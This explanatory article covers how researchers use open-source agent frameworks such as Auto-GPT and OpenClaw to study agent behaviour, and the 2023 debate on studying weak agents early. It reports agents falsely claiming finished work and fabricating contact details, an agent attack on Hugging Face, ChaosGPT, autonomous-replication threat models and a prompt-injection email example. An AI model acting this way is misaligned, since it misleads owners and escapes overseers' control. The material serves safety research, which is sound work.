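# Using open-source AI agent frameworks for empirical research on agent behaviour

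## What an open-source agent framework is and what a researcher can see in it

An open-source agent framework is a program that runs a language model in a loop and connects it to tools such as a web browser or an email client. Anyone may read, change and run its source code. Auto-GPT, released in March 2023, was the first to reach a wide audience. OpenClaw followed in November 2025. Researchers use these frameworks to observe what a language model does, and how it goes wrong, when it can act on a real computer for hours or weeks.

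An agent framework (some papers call it a harness or a scaffold) is software that lets a language model use tools. The model itself can only produce text. It cannot open a file or send a message, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Chatbot software therefore sends it the whole conversation each time the person types a message, shows the reply and waits for the next message. An agent framework sends the conversation along with a list of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a shell command or a web search. When the model's output contains a request for a tool in the agreed format, the framework runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

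An agent is a language model combined with software, the framework, that runs it in a loop so that it can take actions towards a goal over many steps. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of six OpenClaw agents over two weeks, uses much the same definition. The language model inside the agent is called the backbone model, and the full record of one run (model outputs, tool calls and their results, in order) is called a trajectory. It helps to distinguish the model from the framework because faults in either can look the same from the outside. If an agent deletes the wrong file, for example, the model may have produced a bad command, or the framework may have cut off the instruction that would have prevented the deletion.

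### The loop in its first form

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT at the end of March 2023. Its user typed in a name and a role for the agent and up to five goals. From there the program repeated one cycle:

1. It built a prompt out of the goals, some standing rules, a list of available commands (search the web, write a file, run Python code), the recent history and older material from a memory store.
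2. It sent the prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid interface.
3. The model returned structured text with fields for its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command.
4. The program showed the command to the user, who could approve it, approve several steps in advance, or switch on a continuous mode that no longer asked.
5. The program ran the command, put the result into the history and the memory store, and went back to the first step.

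The investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI days later. It was smaller still, a script of little more than a hundred lines. The script took the first task off a to-do list, had the model carry it out with earlier results as context, and stored the answer. A second prompt asked the model for new tasks based on that answer, and a third asked it to put the list in order. The original script had no tools, so "carrying out" a task meant writing text about it, and BabyAGI was more a planning loop than an agent in the sense above.

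Auto-GPT's release set off a debate about whether publishing such software was wise. The software was interesting for a researcher because there was so little of it to read. A few prompts and some ordinary code were all that turned GPT-4 from a chatbot into something that pursued a goal.

### OpenClaw and its names

Papers and logs from the winter of 2025–26 may refer to OpenClaw by any of several names. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, started it as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. According to his post *Introducing OpenClaw* on the OpenClaw website, the name Clawd dates from November 2025 and was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model. He changed it to Moltbot, a name from a Discord brainstorm, after Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider, and soon replaced that with OpenClaw. Wikipedia's article *OpenClaw* dates the first release, as Clawdbot, to 24 November 2025 and the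 change to Moltbot to 27 January 2026.

In mid-February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI. He wrote on his blog, steipete, that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay independent, and Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive promising continued support. The foundation is now an American non-profit. According to its launch post on the OpenClaw site, OpenAI is a major donor, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI, and the code keeps its MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Anyone who uses OpenClaw to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's should know about that tie, though they can check the code themselves.

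### What OpenClaw adds to the loop

A user started Auto-GPT in a terminal and watched it run. OpenClaw runs all the time, on a laptop or a rented server, and its owner (the person who sets it up and controls it) talks to it through WhatsApp, Discord or another chat app. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes people using it to send email, summarise inboxes, manage calendars and check in to flights. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that its central process, the gateway, sits between incoming messages and the model and handles routing, queuing and state.

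The cycle itself would be familiar to an Auto-GPT user. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop* it runs from the intake of a message through context assembly, the model call and tool execution to the saving of the result, one run at a time within each conversation. Most of what is new lies in the context, which is everything the framework sends to the model for a run. A large part of it comes from text files in a folder that the project calls the workspace:

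| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions |
| SOUL.md | Persona, boundaries and tone |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style |
| USER.md | Who the owner is and how to address them |
| TOOLS.md | Notes on how to use the tools |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for timed wake-ups |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term memory |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | The script for a first conversation, for new agents only |

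In the versions that the early studies used, the framework put these files into the context on every turn. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists default limits of 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total, and the framework cuts anything over them. A researcher who writes a very long instruction file may therefore be testing only the first part of it. The files also share the context with a lot of other text, which is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. In a sample readout in OpenClaw's *Context*, the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede any conversation) takes up about 9,600 tokens, and the technical descriptions of the tools add another 8,000.

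Memory is also plain text. MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and preferences, and a dated file for each day holds running notes. The framework automatically loads the notes from today and yesterday, and the agent can use a search tool to find anything older. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the framework prompts the agent to save whatever matters, then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* says "there is no hidden state", which is true of the framework, but the model's training also shapes what the agent does, and what the model learned there is not in the folder.

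The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from the group behind *Agents of Chaos*, presents this as the way an agent acquires an identity and new habits without anyone hard-coding them. This also complicates experiments, because an agent may be running on different instructions on its tenth day than on its first. If a conversation on day three led it to rewrite a rule, that conversation keeps affecting its behaviour even after the researchers have forgotten it. Researchers can easily track these changes by saving a dated copy of the folder after each one. Shapira and colleagues did something similar when they charted the edits to one of their agents' files.

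OpenClaw agents can also act without a new message from a person. The main mechanism was the heartbeat, in which the gateway started a turn every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins, according to an older page of the OpenClaw documentation) and prompted the model to go through the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed doing, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway discarded. Scheduled jobs, or cron jobs, run at set times, for example to give a briefing at seven each morning, and can run in a separate session.

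People initiated most of what the agents did in *Agents of Chaos*. Both mechanisms were buggy during the two-week study, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Even after an upgrade fixed some of the bugs, Shapira and colleagues saw no agent use the mechanisms to pursue a longer plan unless a person had spelled out how. A paper's description of an agent as autonomous therefore doesn't establish what triggered each action, but a researcher can look for that in the trajectory.

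The last component is the skill, a shareable package of instructions and scripts that adds an ability. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into a description that helps the agent find it, the instructions themselves, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. At first, the context includes only the skill's name, description and file location. The model has to call the file-reading tool to get the rest, so a researcher can tell from the record whether an agent opened the instructions it was meant to follow. Strangers write many of the skills in the project's public marketplace, which creates additional risks.

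### One email, step by step

Suppose an owner writes to her agent on Discord and asks it to answer Dana's email and accept the Thursday appointment. The agent has a mail program that it can operate from the command line and a skill that explains how. OpenClaw records runs by default, and OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* lists the events it saves. One plausible course of the run looks like this:

1. The gateway checks that the sender may give orders, finds the right conversation and starts a run. The record opens with a start event and metadata. In an exported copy, the metadata include the OpenClaw version, the backbone model, the configuration and the installed skills.
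2. The framework assembles the context from its own base prompt, the workspace files, the list of skills, the conversation so far and the new message. It saves the assembled context and the prompt it submits.
3. The model returns a request to read the mail skill's instruction file. The record now contains the request with its exact arguments, followed by the text of the file as the tool's result.
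4. With that text added to the context, the framework calls the model again. The model returns a shell command that opens Dana's email, and the email comes back as another tool result. This is the point where prompt injection can occur: if the email contains a sentence such as "forward this thread to the following address", the agent may treat it as an instruction. The record preserves the sentence and whatever the agent did next.
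5. The model writes the answer and returns a command to send it. The framework checks the form of the arguments and runs the command. The record shows the recipient, the wording, and the mail program's response, whether a confirmation or an error.
6. The model may then return a request to add a line about the appointment to the day's notes. This happens only if the model produces the request. If it does, the record has the call and the folder has the new line.
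7. The model returns a message to the owner with no further tool request, and the loop ends. The framework saves the message, the token usage, any errors and the final status.

Comparing the fifth step with the seventh is often the most valuable use of such a record. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The chat shows only the agent's announcement, while the trajectory also includes the tool's response. But that response covers only what the mail program did, so a researcher has to check Dana's mailbox to know whether she received anything.

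Researchers have to plan around the recorder's limits. Live capture stops at 10 MiB per session, and the framework truncates any single event above 256 KiB, which a long web page could exceed. Exports leave out passwords, images and local file paths. When OpenClaw clears out an old session, it also deletes the session's runtime record, so researchers running a study for weeks should copy the records elsewhere as they go.

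### What openness gives a researcher

An outsider studying a closed agent product can vary the request and watch the result. A researcher using OpenClaw can also read the instructions and memory that went into a given action, and change them one at a time. The framework has hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where a researcher's own code can run. One hook can replace the workspace files as the framework loads them, and the OpenClaw documentation gives the example of substituting a different persona file. Another can inspect or block a tool call before it runs. A researcher can use these hooks to run the same task under two personas, or to stop every outgoing email while recording that the agent tried to send it.

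A researcher can also read the code to see which safeguards can actually block an action. OpenClaw's system prompt contains a short safety passage about not seeking power or evading oversight, but its documentation describes this passage as advisory. The hard limits are restrictions on tools, approval steps for commands, lists of permitted senders, and the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. When an agent doesn't do something harmful, a researcher can check whether the model declined or the framework prevented it, which are very different findings.

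A researcher can replace the backbone model. In *Agents of Chaos*, four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, whose parameters are public, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, which is available only through its provider. Swapping the model is nearly a controlled experiment, but some other parts of the setup can change with it. OpenClaw adds guidance to the prompt only for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and its *Agent runtime* has a file-editing tool that is on by default only for OpenAI's models. The framework may also switch to a fallback model when a provider fails. It logs the switch, so a researcher who checks the logs can exclude those runs.

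Anyone can also keep a fixed version, which matters a great deal because the software changes so fast. In a later edition of the documentation, the framework loads the workspace files on the first turn of a session instead of on every turn, and TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md are no longer on the list. On that description, an agent's edit to its own persona would take effect in the next session, where previously it applied on the next turn. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the heartbeat becomes an ordinary scheduled job, still every 30 minutes by default, and the program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. Some releases also had problems. OpenClaw's *Peter Steinberger* page lists a post by him, titled *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*, about two versions from April 2026. Two papers that both report using OpenClaw may therefore have studied programs that differ in the mechanism under test. The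 version can change even within one study, as it did on 10 February, partway through the study by Shapira and colleagues.

Disagreements about how the software works are also easier to settle, because a researcher can check the code for any particular version. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a memory system that keeps short-lived data in Redis, a database that runs in a computer's working memory, and long-term knowledge often in a vector database, which retrieves text by similarity of meaning. The project's own documentation instead describes Markdown files, with conversation history in an SQLite database in later versions.

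### What stays hidden

An open-source framework does not make the backbone model open. Most capable models are closed, and a framework reaches them through a paid interface. The researcher can see the text sent to the model and the text it returns, but not its training data, training methods or parameters. Shapira and colleagues separate two sources of an agent's dispositions: the provider's training and system-level constraints, and the owner's instruction files, permissions and settings. With an open framework, the researcher can read the second. If an agent on a closed model refuses a request and nothing in its files explains the refusal, the cause is probably the provider's training or constraints, and an outside researcher can only test guesses about those by trying variations.

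Even the model's input is not always fully visible to a researcher, because providers can add their own text to a prompt. According to the OpenClaw documentation, this text takes up room in the context, but users can't see it. When OpenClaw runs through Codex, OpenAI's agent software, Codex may add instructions and memories after OpenClaw has passed on its part of the prompt. The OpenClaw project keeps reference copies of these prompts for testing, but warns that they are not an exact record of what OpenAI receives.

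A public-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 removes some of the difficulty, because a researcher with enough hardware can store the exact parameters and run them years later, though the developer may have published little about its training. The provider of a closed model can change it without changing its name, or withdraw it. A complete trajectory would still document what the agent did, but nobody could run the experiment again.

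## The case for studying agents while they are still weak

When Auto-GPT came out in the spring of 2023, it could do very little, but later agents seemed likely to do much more. Some people who worried about advanced AI welcomed it anyway. They argued that the mistakes of weak agents would do little harm, and that people could learn from them before stronger agents arrived. Writers made the same case for OpenClaw three years later.

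### The agent overhang argument

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, set out the argument in *On AutoGPT* in April 2023. He wanted to avoid what he called an agent overhang. In writing about AI, an overhang is an ability that already exists but that nobody has put to use, so that it may arrive all at once when somebody does. GPT-4 had no goals of its own, in his view, but a modest amount of code could give it some. His argument has roughly these steps:

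1. People can turn a language model into an agent by putting code around it.
2. They will do so, and no appeal to restraint will stop them.
3. Models will keep improving in the meantime. If people start building agents late, the first agents will be highly capable.
4. If people start now, the first agents will be weak, and later ones will become stronger gradually.
5. Weak agents that go wrong do limited damage, which gives people warnings and a chance to correct errors.
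6. It is therefore better to turn current models into agents now.

His evidence for the second step was ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT that somebody set up within weeks of the software's release and instructed to cause mayhem and destroy the human race. It made no real progress, but it showed that if software lets people give an agent any goal, someone will quickly try one of the worst.

The second step also limits the conclusion. If people will build agents whatever anyone says, nobody is choosing between agents now and agents later. Mowshowitz has then given a reason not to regret Auto-GPT, which is weaker than a reason to build more of it. People can still choose how closely they study existing agents, and he did call for experiments at every stage to find out how much damage agents could do.

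One of Mowshowitz's proposals was to put an agent into an online game, tell it to collect as much gold as possible, and see whether it tried to take over the game's world. The instructions could not mention taking over. The agent would need to know how to play, and the game would need to offer a way to gain power beyond building one strong character, such as buying extra accounts with game money. He noted that an agent able to talk to human players might also affect the world outside the game, so the same test would not be safe with a much more capable agent.

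Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step. Gradual progress helps only if people notice the failures of weak agents, understand them correctly and change something as a result.

### Accidents as alarms

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, posted on the forum LessWrong the same month, Seth Herd expected programs like Auto-GPT to make large language models (LLMs) considerably more capable, which he called terrible news. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend.) But he also thought that seeing agents think would shift public opinion. ChaosGPT had given him his first gut-level fear of being killed by AI, although he considered it too stupid to get very far.

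In the comments under the post, a reader developed this into an argument about alarms. The reader imagined a future Auto-GPT that breaks into a supercomputer cluster while pursuing some other goal. OpenAI can stop it by cutting off its access, because it depends on a model it can reach only through OpenAI's paid interface. Frightened governments then limit the training of larger models, and humanity survives. The reader didn't want such an accident, but hoped that if accidents were coming anyway, the first big one would be survivable.

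This reasoning applies only to closed models. No single company can shut off an agent that runs on a model with public parameters, and the reader thought that by the time such an agent first did something frightening, it might be too late for anyone to respond. Auto-GPT's code was open, but it ran on a closed model. OpenClaw works with both open and closed models.

People also have to recognise a warning sign when it comes. Another commenter asked whether anyone would be able to tell that Auto-GPT was behind an attack. Even if people know the cause, they may disagree about what the event means unless they have said beforehand what would worry them. Mowshowitz responded to a suggestion that the ultimate test of an agent was whether it could make money by asking if anyone would commit in advance to treating success as a warning. One of his readers answered that an agent that profited from small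 price differences would be slightly alarming, while one that profited by planting a false story in the press would be very alarming.

Nobody had agreed on such a test before ChaosGPT, and commenters on Herd's post drew opposite conclusions from it. One wanted its author prosecuted, and another thought it would do great good for public awareness. A third felt less worried than before, because the agent had made no progress towards its goal and had planned worse than expected. If a single harmless demonstration can frighten one informed reader and reassure another, it's hard to be confident that early failures will push people towards caution.

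### Agents that plan in plain language

A separate argument for this kind of agent is that people can read its plans. Herd thought that Auto-GPT and BabyAGI would be very easy to interpret because they "think in English". The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made the fullest case for this in a 2023 essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They used the term "language agent" for a system that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences and uses a language model to work out what to do next.

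Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared language agents with agents that learn from a numerical reward. Designers find it difficult to write a reward that captures what they want. In one well-known case, developers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by giving it points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled through the same targets and never finished the race. A designer can tell a language agent to win. In another experiment, a program learned to open chests with keys, then kept collecting keys when it already had more than enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language model to work out that spare keys are useless.

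They also tried to put numbers on the benefit. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated in 2021 how likely a catastrophe from loss of control would be if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. He multiplied four probabilities:

- 0.4 that it is much harder to build such systems safely than to build equally useful ones that may seek power;
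- 0.65 that some of them will meet situations in which they do seek power;
- 0.4 that this will go as far as permanently disempowering humanity;
- 0.95 that this would be an existential catastrophe.

The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divided the first and third numbers by ten and halved the second, which gave about 0.05 per cent. Reducing the three numbers by a half, a quarter and a half instead gave 1.9 per cent, nearly 40 times as much. Because they chose the size of the cuts by their own judgement, the calculation is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as an estimate of how much safer language agents are.

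The argument assumes that the written plan is the real reason for what the agent does. Turpin and colleagues had found evidence against this. A hint in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model, which then gave reasons that never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 did not show the effect when they tried it. The first reply looks weak for an agent like OpenClaw, which reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and these could contain hints. They also argued that the model would have no incentive to give misleading answers because it would not know that its outputs were driving an agent. But OpenClaw's prompt gives the model a list of its tools and the files that define its role.

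Another doubt was whether agents would keep using plain English. A commenter on Herd's post pointed out that thinking in a compressed language of their own might be more efficient. The reply was that the gain would probably be small, and that developers need readable text to find faults in their own systems. Even a readable plan that isn't fully reliable is useful to a researcher, because the trajectory also contains the tool calls, and any mismatch between the plan and the calls is worth investigating.

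### What the agents of 2023 could do

Mowshowitz's short answer was that Auto-GPT had achieved nothing so far, though he allowed that some people found it useful for market research. Otherwise it lost focus, left work half done and got caught in loops. A commenter on Herd's post had spent several days with Auto-GPT and BabyAGI and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful work out of them. They went off track even when they only had to write blog posts from a list. The same model had seemed much more coherent in ordinary chats, and the commenter concluded that a person's constant small corrections had contributed more to that coherence than anyone had realised.

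ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, tested agents more systematically. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues asked how close agents were to what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to make money, buy computing power, install their own model and software on new machines, and change their approach when something failed, all without help. Such an agent might run as thousands of copies for years, and it would be very hard to set a limit on the harm it could cause.

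The team built four agents from three models (two versions of GPT-4 and one of Claude) and three frameworks, and gave each agent the same 12 tasks. A human overseer checked actions that could affect the outside world and sometimes simulated their results instead of carrying them out. When a model refused a task, the overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, and let it continue from there. The results therefore measure the agents' ability to do the tasks, not their willingness.

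| Task | Agents that completed it, out of four |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 |
| Look up an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 |
| List the ten most-read BBC articles | 1 |
| Any of the eight harder tasks | 0 |

In total, the agents completed nine of 48 runs. The harder tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing a language model on a rented server. The agents often produced a sensible plan and carried out many of its steps, then failed to recover when something went wrong. One agent got stuck in a loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't complete. Another invented names and email addresses when it was supposed to look up a company's new employees. When the same agent had to make sure that its own program would restart after a crash, it tested its solution with a command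 that would have permanently shut down the real program if it had been running on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from autonomous replication, and that casual users of the same models were highly unlikely to get close to it without fine-tuning (further training of the model on chosen examples). They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models. Better frameworks or larger models could change it, possibly quite suddenly, and so could fine-tuning. They already had a hint that fine-tuning could matter, because the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, which had been fine-tuned to be more helpful and harmless, completed a few tasks that an earlier version had not.

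The Auto-GPT team and several academic researchers also tested agents on the open internet. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (2023), Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues checked 100 of Auto-GPT's outputs by hand and found one that had strayed from its task and none that was unsafe.

### Whether findings carry over to stronger agents

Thane Ruthenis, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), would not have found such results reassuring. The classic fears about AI concern systems that model the world as well as people do and plan in secret to get what they want. Ruthenis thought that language models were not such systems and would not become so merely by getting larger. If so, their good behaviour is no evidence about the systems that people fear, just as studying the computer-controlled opponents in a shooting game from around 2000 would not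 show how a language model works, although people call both AI. In his view, the models were safe for the same reason that they were limited, so removing the limits would also remove the safety.

One commenter accepted the weaker claim that a chatbot's failure to cause a catastrophe provides little evidence about more powerful systems, but thought "nearly no data" was a considerable overstatement. Careful experiments on current models could still provide useful evidence, for example by deliberately creating a fault and studying it. Ruthenis conceded that the title might have been too strong but stood by his main point.

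The same commenter suggested that a powerful agent might still be able to plan only by writing its thoughts out. A language model passes its input through the network once for each token it produces. If it cannot work out a scheme within a single pass, it has to do so in text that people can read. The commenter put the chance at around 15 per cent that AI could automate research and development while still having this limitation, and another commenter thought it much more likely. If that happened, the agents that researchers study today would share an important limitation with the later ones.

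Ruthenis's objection seems strongest against reassuring findings. A weak agent that doesn't deceive its owner may just be unable to. The objection has less force against faults that researchers do find, especially faults in how people set the agent up. If a framework gives an agent full access to its owner's email, a stronger model in that framework has the same access. Some faults in the models have lasted too. One of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 described the steps of a task without doing them, and in 2026 *Agents of Chaos* recorded agents that reported finishing work they had not finished.

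Other findings from 2023 did not last as well. The same group suspected that the loops depended on small details of the setup. By early 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *We Just Got a Peek at How Crazy a World With AI Agents May Be*, the latest agents could sometimes carry out projects that took several hours. One commenter on Herd's post had come close to treating looping as a permanent feature of language-model agents, which would have been a serious mistake. The commenter argued that if GPT-4 had the underlying ability, even a crude program around it should have been enough, so Auto-GPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach. Another replied that the surrounding program could matter a lot, because a fantasy role-playing game they ran with ChatGPT went much better when the prompt included a summary of the earlier conversation. They disagreed about whether the fault lay in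 the model or the framework, and neither could settle it by watching Auto-GPT fail.

Sarah Constantin had a more specific reason to doubt that Auto-GPT was an early form of anything dangerous. In an essay on why she was not an AI doomer, which Mowshowitz discussed, she agreed that a sufficiently powerful AI with its own goals would threaten humanity and that people would probably be unable to stop it. But she didn't expect such an AI in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s either. She thought it would need to understand cause and effect, and to keep the same goal even when its way of describing the world changed. A chess program trained on one notation, for example, generally cannot use what it has learned in another. She thought language models were nowhere near having either ability.

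Mowshowitz replied that a model of the world could hardly work without cause and effect, so AI models would learn it as they improved. He thought that after a few years of tinkering by the whole internet, a surrounding program could keep an agent to its goal about as well as people keep to theirs. He was most confident that Constantin had underestimated the money to be made from agents. Agents can now complete longer tasks, which suggests that they have become better at sticking to a goal. This doesn't show that an agent could keep its goal through a complete change in how it represents the world, which is a much harder test. The period that Constantin's forecast covers is also far from over.

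### Complacency and faster progress

Early study could also do harm if people learn the wrong lesson. Ruthenis described a developer who correctly concludes that current systems are safe and from then on remembers only that "AI is safe". Later the developer makes a small design change that removes a limitation. The original conclusion depended on that limitation, but the developer doesn't notice and has no tools ready for a system that schemes.

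A commenter under Herd's post mentioned a milder case. Someone had given an early agent the goal of producing paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI risk, and it had turned to alignment research instead. The commenter attributed this to GPT-4's safety training and to how often people online connect paperclips with the danger of AI. An agent on a model without that background might have behaved quite differently, so an observer could be wrong to conclude from this case that agents come with good judgement built in.

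Researchers can guard against this by stating what a reassuring result depends on. Kinniment and colleagues did so when they limited their conclusion to particular models without fine-tuning. Second Thoughts similarly described OpenClaw in 2026 as both unreliable and wildly unsafe. The journalist Casey Newton had spent days teaching it to prepare a morning briefing, which worked for one day and then kept breaking. By the end, the agent could not tell him which services he had connected it to. Second Thoughts compared OpenClaw to a puppy that growls at a stranger. The puppy is not dangerous yet, but the growl shows something about how it may behave as an adult. This is a reasonable way to treat harmless misbehaviour, as long as the observer remembers that a more capable agent can also do things the weak one never tried.

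Another objection is that people who tinker with agents make them more capable. Kinniment and colleagues found that the quality of the framework and its prompts appeared to make a significant difference to what an agent could do. Anyone who publishes a better framework therefore also makes it available to people who want to build something like ChaosGPT. Mowshowitz thinks working agents would be so valuable that companies would pursue them anyway. This is a convincing reason to think capable agents would arrive without the tinkering, but a less convincing reason to think they would arrive just as soon.

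Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, though enthusiastic about language agents, claimed only that people who were going to invest in agents anyway should choose the kind that plans in language. They did not recommend making agents more capable, and they allowed that it might be safer to build none. Researchers can also study agents without releasing improvements to them. Kinniment and colleagues published transcripts of their runs and described how their agents worked, but withheld the code. Developers of an open-source framework cannot withhold their code, which is one reason some people argue that open agents spread faster than safeguards.

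### The 2023 predictions, three years later

Mowshowitz ended his essay with a long list of predictions. He apologised for leaving most of them undated and expected to change his mind about many by the end of May. The few with some kind of date have a mixed record.

| Prediction in April 2023 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2023, people will have set agents loose on the internet that nobody can control or shut down | No well-documented case from 2023 fits, and the results of Kinniment and colleagues make one unlikely |
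| Virtual worlds full of language-model characters will appear within months, with a popular one within the year and many in 2024 | Early versions did appear in 2023, but none became a mainstream hit that year |
| Agents will start to matter economically with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that takes long | OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and agents that write software came into wide use that year, so about a year was too soon |

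Mowshowitz's predictions about what people would do with agents were more accurate, though most had no dates. He expected Auto-GPT and its relatives to remain severely limited in the short term, with no string of major incidents or accomplishments. He thought large companies would keep a person in the loop for a good while, and that pressure to take agents "off the leash" would grow. In early 2026 Second Thoughts reported that products such as OpenAI's Codex asked for permission before doing anything potentially dangerous, often exasperating their users, while OpenClaw had free access to the computer it ran on. Mowshowitz also warned that people who let agents read their email would probably regret it because of prompt injection. Second Thoughts still considered the gullibility of agents the biggest concern about OpenClaw.

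Herd's prediction was also too early. He expected the internet to fill within a year with bots that think things up and do them, but many people first saw anything similar in 2026, on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. These timing errors fit the fourth step of the overhang argument quite well, because people had about three years to use, break and study agents that were still fairly weak.

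### Where the alarm came from

The alarm argument has had one serious test so far. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had found on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about a week earlier. Axios reported the same month, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had since paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

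In 2023, Herd's reader imagined something fairly close to this, a survivable break-in by agents whose model a single company controlled. The pause that followed supports the idea that an accident can lead a developer to slow down. But the agents belonged to a leading laboratory and were no longer weak. Nothing hobbyists did with Auto-GPT or OpenClaw seems to have led a developer to stop training. According to Second Thoughts, one of the more dramatic OpenClaw stories, in which an owner had to unplug the computer to stop the agent, may have been staged.

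The case for studying open agents early therefore depends much more on what researchers can learn from them than on whether their accidents frighten anyone. Outsiders can rerun a failure they find in OpenClaw with a different model or different permissions, which they cannot do with the Hugging Face attack.

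## Controlled tests that separate the model from the framework

In a live experiment such as *Agents of Chaos*, people interact with running agents over days or weeks, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Such an experiment is less useful for showing whether the model or the framework caused them, because each agent has its own owner, files and conversation history. In a controlled test, researchers give the same tasks to several agents, start every run from the same files, and change only the model or only the framework. They also repeat each run, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

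Open frameworks make this design practical because a researcher can connect models from competing companies to the same code and restore the same workspace before each run. Without such a comparison, a score for a model alone is hard to interpret, because the framework can change the result. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which covers a set of command-line tasks for agents, lists scores for pairs of model and framework.

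### A worked example

Suppose researchers test two models, A and B, in two frameworks, X and Y. The agent has to summarise an inbox in which one email contains a planted instruction, and a run counts as a failure if the agent follows it. The researchers run each combination 100 times. The numbers here are invented:

| Failures in 100 runs | Framework X | Framework Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 20 |
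| Model B | 30 | 60 |

Switching from model A to model B adds 20 failures in framework X and 40 in framework Y, so the average effect of the model is 30 percentage points. Switching from X to Y adds 10 failures with model A and 30 with model B, an average of 20 points. The model's effect is 20 points larger in Y than in X. Statisticians call this difference the interaction, and it means that the effect of one choice depends on the other. A researcher who tested only model A would think framework Y was a little worse than X and would miss the 30 failures that Y adds with model B.

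Whether there is an interaction also depends on the unit. Framework Y doubles the failures with either model, so there is an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios. An owner who wants to know how many extra failures to expect needs the percentage points, while the ratio may be a better clue to the mechanism.

Studies with many models and frameworks often report instead the shares of the variation due to the model, the framework and their interaction. To calculate these, a researcher squares each combination's distance from the overall average (30 in this example) and adds up the squares, which gives 1,400. The differences between the model averages account for 900 of this (about 64%), the differences between the framework averages for 400 (about 29%), and the interaction for 100 (about 7%).

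These shares depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. If model B had failed 12 times in X and 24 times in Y, the framework's share would be 92% instead of 29%, although Y would still double the failures with both models.

### How many runs are enough

A researcher who sees no failures in 20 independent runs can rule out failure rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% for 20 runs at a failure rate of 14%.

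| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even 1% may be too much for an agent that answers 100 emails a day.

Comparisons need even more runs. In the invented example, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 points for the average effect of the model or the framework, and about ±16 points for the interaction, which is a difference between two differences. With only 20 runs per combination, the interaction's margin would grow to about ±37 points, so a real interaction of 20 points could easily look like zero.

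The calculation also assumes that one run doesn't affect the next. An OpenClaw agent can write to its own memory, so a mistake in the first run may influence the other 19 unless the researchers restore the workspace before each run. Repeating a task gives information only about that task. *ClawBench* (2026), an early benchmark from the OpenClaw project, has 19 tasks, so if they count equally, each is worth more than five percentage points of the score, however often an agent repeats it.

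### A comparison of six OpenClaw-type agents

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies had built on it. They wrote 205 requests that an attacker might make, in 13 categories that follow the usual stages of a network attack. The early categories cover gathering information and getting in, and the later ones include stealing passwords, sending data out and destroying files. The attack success rate, the share of requests that the agent carried out, ranged from 16% for MaxClaw, a MiniMax cloud service, to 55% for Tencent's QClaw.

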